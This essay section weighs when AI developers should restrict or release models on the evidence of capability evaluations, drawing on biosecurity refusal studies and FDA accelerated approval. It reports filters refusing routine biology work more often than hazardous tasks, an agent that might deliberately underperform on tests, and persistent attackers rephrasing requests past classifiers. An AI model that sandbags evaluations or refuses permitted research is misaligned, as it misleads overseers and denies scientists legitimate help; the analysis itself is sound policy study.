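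If an unneeded restriction counts as one unit of loss and a missed danger as 50, restricting all 1,000 models leads to a loss of 900 units, and releasing them all leads to a loss of 5,000. Following the good test leads to a loss of 610, with 360 from false alarms and 250 from five missed dangers. Following the weak test leads to a loss of 2,360, so a developer with a weak test would do better to ignore it and restrict everything.

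### How the verdict depends on the costs

The table applies the same rule at other cost ratios.

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with an unneeded restriction | Restrict above | No test (10%) | Low score, good test (0.9%) | Low score, weak test (6.9%) | High score, good test (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 5 times | 17% | Release | Release | Release | Restrict |
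| 10 times | 9% | Restrict | Release | Release | Restrict |
| 50 times | 2% | Restrict | Release | Restrict | Restrict |
| 200 times | 0.5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The good test affects the decision at any ratio between about 4 and 108, while the weak test affects it only between 6 and 13.5. Someone who puts the ratio in the thousands would restrict every model whatever its score, so they have no reason to pay for testing.

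The ratio is hard to estimate because missing a danger raises the chance of a catastrophe without making it certain. Suppose a dangerous model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. The ratio is then 50 if an unneeded restriction costs $20 million a year in lost research and other benefits, but only 5 if it costs $200 million. The forecasters' risk curve for biology is one of the few sources for the added chance of an epidemic, and it gives only a rough estimate.

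The rule also shows how good a test must be before a low score can justify release. At a ratio of 50, with the other numbers unchanged, the test must catch at least 89% of dangerous models. If catching a dangerous model depends on all three of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, and the assumptions fail independently, each must hold for about 96% of dangerous models. Evaluators could estimate how often the elicitation assumption holds by testing themselves on models with known hidden abilities, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how many routes to harm they have overlooked.

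### Safeguards and open weights

Developers can also release a model with safeguards. Suppose these prevent 95% of the harm a dangerous model would otherwise do, and the legitimate requests they block cost a fifth as much as restricting the model altogether. At a ratio of 50, the expected cost per model is:

| Result | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
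| Low score, good test (0.9%) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Low score, weak test (6.9%) | 3.45 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| High score, good test (21%) | 10.4 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Releasing with safeguards has the lowest loss in every row, including the first, where releasing without them would also have been acceptable. Safeguards also make the decision depend less on the quality of the test. Weak elicitation adds 3 units to the loss from releasing without safeguards, but only 0.14 to the loss from releasing with them.

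After a high score, though, release with safeguards is only slightly better than restriction. If the safeguards prevented less than 94% of the harm, restriction would be the better choice. A developer in that position needs good evidence about its safeguards, and a better capability test would help it little.

Publishing the weights removes most of the middle option, although built-in refusals may still discourage casual misuse. In the example, therefore, only a low score on the good test justifies publication.

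Publishing a model's weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose a developer that runs the model on its own servers would discover the danger and withdraw the model after a fifth of the expected harm had occurred. The ratio would fall from 50 to 10 and the limit would rise to 9%, so even a low score on the weak test would be enough. For published weights, the ratio would stay at 50. Hosting has this advantage only if something short of a catastrophe reveals the danger, such as better elicitation or a series of blocked attempts.

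The case for restriction is weaker if people can already get a similar model elsewhere. If half of those who would misuse the new model could do just as well with an existing one, restriction prevents only half the harm, so the ratio falls to 25 and the limit rises to nearly 4%.

### When every model scores high

For years, developers argued that their models were too incompetent to be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly that argument stopped working. The biology test LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access.

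In the example, saturation means that safe models score high too. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones now do. Then 10.4% of high scorers are dangerous, almost the same as the 10% the developer started with. Saturation isn't evidence of danger, but it removes the one result that could have justified release without safeguards, and the developer is left with a 10% chance of danger, above its limit of 2%. The true chance is probably higher, since models that saturate a test tend to be more capable at everything else.

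A developer can then look for a better intermediate endpoint, such as a laboratory trial with novices, which can still come out negative when every benchmark is saturated. A negative result is more reassuring when the trial has more power to detect serious uplift. If the trial has the same power as the one by Hong and colleagues and a 5% false alarm rate, a null result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 7% when serious uplift means doubling novices' odds of success, and to about 3% when it means tripling them. Both probabilities are still above the limit. With the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a null result would lower the probability to 0.6%.

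The other option is to argue from safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that a developer would then have to show that the model cannot do dangerous things while closely watched, and that the tests for this were still rudimentary. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops such tests, compared them to bank security. A bank assumes some of its tellers are dishonest and checks whether its precautions would stop them. In the AI tests, people try to defeat the precautions on the model's behalf. To test for misuse, they would act as an attacker.

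The result has to measure the share of attackers stopped, not the share of requests refused. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, someone who rephrases a request 50 times would still get through about 40% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The safeguards would then stop only 60% of these persistent attackers, far short of the 94% needed after a high score. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time, which just meets the requirement, provided the attacker can't open another account. The account rule therefore matters more here than a small improvement in the classifier, but a test that counts refused requests would not measure its effect.

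Some safeguards work however capable the model is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for an AI agent that might deliberately do badly on capability tests. The case relies on checks of the code the agent produces and on physical barriers that work the same way for weak and strong agents, rather than on test scores. But it excludes deliberate misuse by people, which is harder to contain this way because a more capable model can give an attacker more help in response to requests that look innocent.

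### What restriction costs science and defence

Restriction hinders, among others, people whose work reduces the danger. Developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out, so requests from vaccine researchers can look like those from attackers.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well safeguards separate routine tasks from hazardous ones. It tested models from four developers, in 16 configurations, on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as an antivenom researcher might. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein that was identified only in an attached file and was in fact a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and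 from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

Most refusals came from filters that act before the model has reasoned about the request. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The filters seem to have been triggered by words such as "pathogen". The routine tasks were full of such words and the hazardous ones avoided them, so the comparison makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are and overstates how often ordinary biologists are refused. The results are still evidence that a filter can greatly hinder research while stopping few careful attackers.

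Better-targeted refusals can ease the trade-off. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and concluded that developers can increase refusals on high-risk topics without refusing more ordinary biology requests. Better targeting also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm then does less harm, which lowers the limit in the decision rule.

Researchers who are refused by one model can often get an answer from another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports asking several models how a detergent-like substance breaks open human cells, a step that helps laboratories find microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave answers that an expert graded at 85%, and DeepSeek's cost five cents. The test covered only one question and had one grader, but in that case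 the refusal inconvenienced a scientist and would not have stopped an attacker from getting the information.

In cybersecurity, the people a restriction delays may be the ones protecting hospitals and public software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the delay for each group separately. If a group would find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

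e^(−λt).

An immediate release would raise a group's chance of having the capability at a given date by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack it then. Commey's baseline assumes that well-resourced attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. After one year, release would therefore add 39 percentage points for those attackers and 50 for defenders. But it would add nearly 100 for casual attackers, who have hardly any other way to get the capability.

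The rates are assumptions, and when Commey varied them along with the model's other inputs, each of the four release policies came out best under some set of values. The model is most useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who mainly fears states will see little benefit in withholding an AI system that states can soon steal or copy, while someone who mainly fears novices, as many people do in biology, will see much more.

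A head start for selected defenders works only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is now the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the head start. If deployment takes six months on average, a six-month head start succeeds 52% of the time and a one-year head start 64%. Halving the deployment time to three months raises the six-month figure to 74%, so quicker deployment helps more than a longer head start.

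A restriction can at least be lifted. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 down after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, as an anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. The government let the model return about three weeks later, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

### The dispute over the burden of proof

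Some people argue that governments should hold AI restrictions to the same standard as other regulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Restrictions harm people who have done nothing wrong.
2. Governments should impose such harm only on good evidence that it prevents something worse.
3. Nobody has validated dangerous capability evaluations against catastrophic harm.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict models because of these evaluations.

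*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this view to criticise it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. The investor Martin Casado opposed any new kind of regulation until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments.

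The opposing argument starts from the same lack of data:

1. Validating an evaluation against catastrophic harm would require a record of catastrophes.
2. A government that waits for validation will therefore act only after the harm.
3. The harm is grave enough that acting too late is worse than acting unnecessarily.
4. Governments should therefore be willing to restrict models on weaker evidence.

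Supporters of restriction and supporters of release can both accept that restriction harms some people, as the evidence on refusals indicates. They can also accept that the evaluations are unvalidated, since there are no data on the final step leading to catastrophe. They disagree mainly about what counts as good evidence and what to do when it is missing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) accepts theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That is a good reply to anyone who insists on observed harm, but it doesn't establish that predictions about AI are as reliable. Physicists had a tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas biosecurity experts expected models to help novices in the laboratory far more than they did. Still, a person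 can demand strong evidence without requiring that harm has already occurred. The two camps are less distinct than their slogans suggest, and Bommasani also helped write the earlier call for a high standard.

Waiting may also produce less information than people expect. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

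Their historical examples are less convincing. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The warnings were right in both cases, so the examples can't show how often early warnings are wrong. One was wrong in 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable given what officials knew, but acting on a false alarm can also injure people.

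In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to test models, report results and admit outside assessors. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but not a duty to collect evidence. Such duties don't prevent harm directly, so their value depends on whether they improve later decisions. In the invented example, the good test saves 290 units per 1,000 models compared with restricting everything, so it is worth running if the burden of testing is less than 0.29 units per model. Casper and colleagues call the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible, which is probably true for large developers but less obviously so for small ones.

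Without such duties, the companies that would bear the cost of regulation also control most of the evidence for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to US agencies, describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain influence over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. If the government has to prove danger before it can restrict a model, a company benefits from not looking for danger. Requiring the company to prove safety before release gives it a reason to run a good test, but also to exaggerate how good the test was.

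That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't settle which models those are. The 10% in the example is invented, and sceptics object that nobody has past data to estimate such a number. The objection applies equally to release. A developer that accepts that releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a safe one, and still releases a model, is acting as if the chance of danger were below 2%, whether or not it has written a number down.

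People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the starting probability. At a ratio of 50, anyone who starts between 0.8% and 19% should restrict a model that scores high on the good test and release one that scores low. A sceptic at 1% and a pessimist at 15% could therefore commit to the same rule before seeing the result. With the weak test, the range shrinks to 1.3% to 2.9%, so the result would not change most people's decisions.

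## Provisional decisions and the studies that should confirm them

A regulator that can't yet tell whether a surrogate is reliable can approve a drug provisionally and require a study to find out. The FDA has done this since 1992 under accelerated approval, which it created during the AIDS epidemic. The disease has to be serious, with few good treatments, and the company has to show that its drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a study to confirm that benefit. The FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one if the study confirms the benefit, and can withdraw the drug if it doesn't or if the company never finishes the study.

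Patients can gain a good deal from earlier access to drugs. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that accelerated approvals in cancer had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient.

### How often the later study confirms the benefit

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. By then, 54% had become ordinary approvals, the FDA or the company had withdrawn 13%, and the rest were waiting for a result. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)* extends the record to the end of 2025, leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, and finds that 60% were converted and 14% withdrawn. In both counts, about four in five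 of the approvals with a final decision became ordinary ones.

Unfavorable findings have often come late. The table uses figures from *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen.

| Years of approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending at the end of 2021 | Median time to withdrawal |
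|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 10.4 years |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 9.7 years |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 3.5 years |

The fall to 3.5 years overstates the improvement, because no drug approved since 2012 had been on sale for ten years when the count ended. Later withdrawals from that group will raise the median.

Conversion also doesn't always mean patients benefited. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a Harvard study of 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. The gap exists because a company can confirm one surrogate with another. Of all 48 conversions in the study, which ran to 2023, 40% rested on overall survival, 44% on progression-free survival, and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage. One drug was converted despite a negative trial.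 A developer would do something similar by confirming a virology benchmark with a second written test.

A late confirmatory study is a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA converted to full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials first. Companies have little reason to hurry a study that could take a product off the market. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule.

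### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports a trial of 463 women in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011. Premature birth was an intermediate endpoint, and the organisers had not designed the trial to measure the true endpoint, which was whether babies died or became seriously ill.

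The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were about equally common on Makena (11.0%) and on placebo (11.5%), according to CMA Joule, and serious illness among the babies was no less common on Makena. The earlier result on the intermediate endpoint, premature birth, didn't hold up. Because Makena prevented few premature births or none, the trial hardly tested the usual worry about surrogates, which is that they won't predict the outcome.

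The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled the wrong women. Their risk was indeed lower. In the first trial, *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate*, 30.7% of women on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, nearly three times the rate in the second. Because Makena was already approved and American doctors were prescribing it, the organisers struggled to recruit American women and found 61% of their participants in Russia and Ukraine. But FDA staff looked for groups of women who benefited and found none (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

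FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020. Covis asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal and 12 years after first approving the drug.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because it expected them to fail. It later found a slight benefit in only one. The FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval, but in June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Three advisers resigned. The FDA's own statisticians had found no association in the trials between changes in amyloid and how patients fared, according to the Federation of American Scientists'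 *Confirming Hope*.

Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has measured yet. Biogen had already measured its drug's effect, and the results were unconvincing. Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed called this kind of use a "salvage option" and thought it was a sign that a drug would fail.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in approved studies. Its list price was $56,000 a year, according to the Institute for Progress, so few people took it. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody is likely to find out whether it worked. Amyloid may still be a useful surrogate for some drugs, since lecanemab, which also clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large 2022 trial, but that result came after the FDA's decision.

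A developer would make the same mistake by releasing a model because it scored low on a written test, even though a laboratory trial had found worrying uplift. When two sound measures disagree, the developer should base the decision on the one closer to the harm.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. It also made companies report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gave the FDA a quicker way to withdraw drugs. Withdrawals already in progress were exempt, so the quicker process did not apply to Makena. The maker of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was the first company to contest a withdrawal under the new rules. That case took seven months, compared with 11 months for bevacizumab under the old rules.

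Starting confirmatory trials early probably matters most. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs won full approval nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was already running. Companies with better drugs may also start sooner, so requiring an early start may not save two years for every drug. Under FDA guidance issued since the reform, a trial counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. Labels must also describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

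The law doesn't force the FDA to act on a bad result. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA still converted the provisional approval to a full one and extended the treatment to more patients. After several patients died of liver failure, it told the company to stop shipping, then partly relented when families protested. The families had reasons to protest, since the disease is fatal and some secondary measures had improved. But companies that expect this much flexibility have less to fear from a failed trial.

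### Righetti's proposal for AI

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposed something similar for AI in a February 2026 essay for METR. Developers have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti would therefore keep using benchmarks to inform each release, and run a laboratory trial about twice a year to check whether they still predict what people can do.

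The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial adds little, although each model needs enough participants of its own. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money and suggests that developers pool their funding or that government institutes run the trials. Organisers could also recruit continuously and give each new group the newest model.

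The proposal depends on releases being reversible. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. The developer would need those safeguards ready, because a good classifier can take months to build.

How much extra risk a planned trial can justify depends on its statistical power. Take the earlier example in which releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a safe one, so that a developer should release only if the chance of danger is below 2%. Suppose a model stays in use for two years and would do its harm at a steady rate. Trials start every six months and take four months to produce a result, so a model waits seven months on average. The expected share of the harm that happens anyway is

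1 − (chance that the trial detects the danger) × 17/24.

| Confirmatory trial | Share of harm that happens anyway | Release if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% |
| 36% chance of detecting the danger | 75% | 2.6% |
| 95% chance of detecting the danger | 33% | 5.8% |

The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If people fear a doubling, promising another trial of that size would justify hardly any extra risk. Promising a trial with 95% power would nearly triple the acceptable chance of danger.

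### Why open weights break the condition

If a trial finds substantial uplift from a model whose weights are already public, the developer can warn people and hold back its next model, but it can't take the old one back from people who want to misuse it. The same is true if the weights are stolen. Published weights belong in the first row of the table, however good the trial is.

A developer can take down a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but users keep the information they already got from it. If an attacker has a working plan by the third month and access ends in the seventh, the attacker loses only further advice.

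A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could host the model first, wait for the trial and publish only if the result was acceptable. The trial would have to test a version that has no safeguards and that skilled users have retrained for the task. Outside researchers would have to wait most of a year for the weights, though the developer could give them to some researchers earlier under contract.

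### Decisions that hide their own mistakes

A team that acts on test scores also stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the scores are reliable. Under Schultzberg's rule for software products, a team runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. If high scores stop predicting that users benefit, the results of those tests may not change. Schultzberg proves that the same test results are compatible with any rate of harmful releases, from 0% to 100%.

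In a simulation, changes that raise the score past a certain point make things slightly worse for users, as might happen once engineers learn what the grader scores highly. The team ships about 19 of every 150 proposed changes. Its rule is meant to ensure that no more than 10% of shipped changes fail to help, but the actual share rises to 31%, or about six per round. Statistical monitoring of the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

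The remedy is random auditing. If the team runs an A/B test on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped without one, it catches the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds. Bad releases after the break fall from 59 per run to 23.

AI developers face the same problem if they run laboratory trials only on models with worrying scores. Restricted models are also hard to learn from, because if nobody misuses one, the restriction may have worked or may never have been necessary.

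An evaluator should choose the models to audit at random, because a developer would be tempted to pick those most likely to pass. The audit rate also has to be high, because AI developers release few leading models and, as Schultzberg points out, a team that ships few changes needs to audit a large share of them. If evaluators cleared three dangerous models in a year and audited one release in five, they would have about an even chance of auditing at least one dangerous model. Auditing three in five would raise that chance to 94%.

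### What an audit could measure safely

A software team can audit the outcome it cares about, but an audit for catastrophic misuse has to use something milder.

Harmless laboratory work is the obvious choice for the audit. Participants use the models under supervision, so evaluators can also test restricted models and find unnecessary restrictions as well as missed dangers.

Developers can also look for attempted misuse on their own services. They need to sample conversations that their classifier did not flag, or they will never learn what it misses. A simple random sample would be nearly useless. If one conversation in a million seeks help with a biological weapon, reviewers who read 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. If all such requests occur among the one conversation in 1,000 that touches on relevant biology, 10,000 conversations drawn at random from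 that group would contain about ten. Some attackers will disguise their purpose well enough to stay out of the group, and reading people's conversations intrudes on their privacy.

A developer could estimate how much the reviewers miss by hiring people to pose as attackers. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 staged attempts and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real attempts in the conversations they read. The estimate will be too low if real attackers hide better than hired ones.

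Incident reports can cover what a developer can't see, including misuse of published weights. After a foiled plot, investigators could record which model the plotters used, what information they got from it and whether they could have found that information elsewhere. One confirmed case of decisive help would be strong evidence of danger. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law's definition of these incidents leaves out most blocked attempts. Blocked attempts are far more common than harm and therefore easier to learn from.

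### Terms for a provisional release

Seriously ill patients who take a provisionally approved drug can weigh the risk for themselves, but the people who would die in an epidemic have no such choice. That is a reason to start with narrower access than a drug company would get and to settle the terms before release. The terms below are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Named study | A laboratory trial run by an outside body, in which 500 novices use either the model without its safeguards or the internet alone. Enrolment starts before release |
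| Deadline | A public result within eight months of release, with progress reports every two months |
| Result that triggers withdrawal | The upper end of the 95% interval for uplift on a typical task reaches 2, or investigators confirm that the model gave decisive help in a real attempt |
| Enforcer | A regulator that can limit the model to vetted users |

As with the FDA's limits for diabetes drugs, an inconclusive trial counts against release. The Active Site trial would have triggered withdrawal because its upper limit was 2.62, above the threshold of 2. With the same estimate, it would have needed roughly 500 participants instead of 153 to bring the upper limit below that. A developer that thinks the threshold is too strict can object before the trial starts, when nobody knows whom a looser one would favour.

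The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the date. A drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so delay helps the company. Eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won accelerated approval in 2016, and in April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues reported that its maker was still selling it without having delivered the confirmatory data on time. If general access to an AI model instead ended on the deadline unless the developer had produced a result, the developer would lose by delaying.

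Someone outside the company also needs to enforce the terms. In 92% of withdrawals, Ronnebaum found, the manufacturer itself asked the FDA to end the approval, and companies have formally contested only three. They mostly give in because they expect to lose. An AI developer that breaks its own policy faces no such pressure and can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. California can fine a developer under SB 53 but can't use that law to take a model off the market. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing, but doesn't specify what trial result should lead the Commission to do so.
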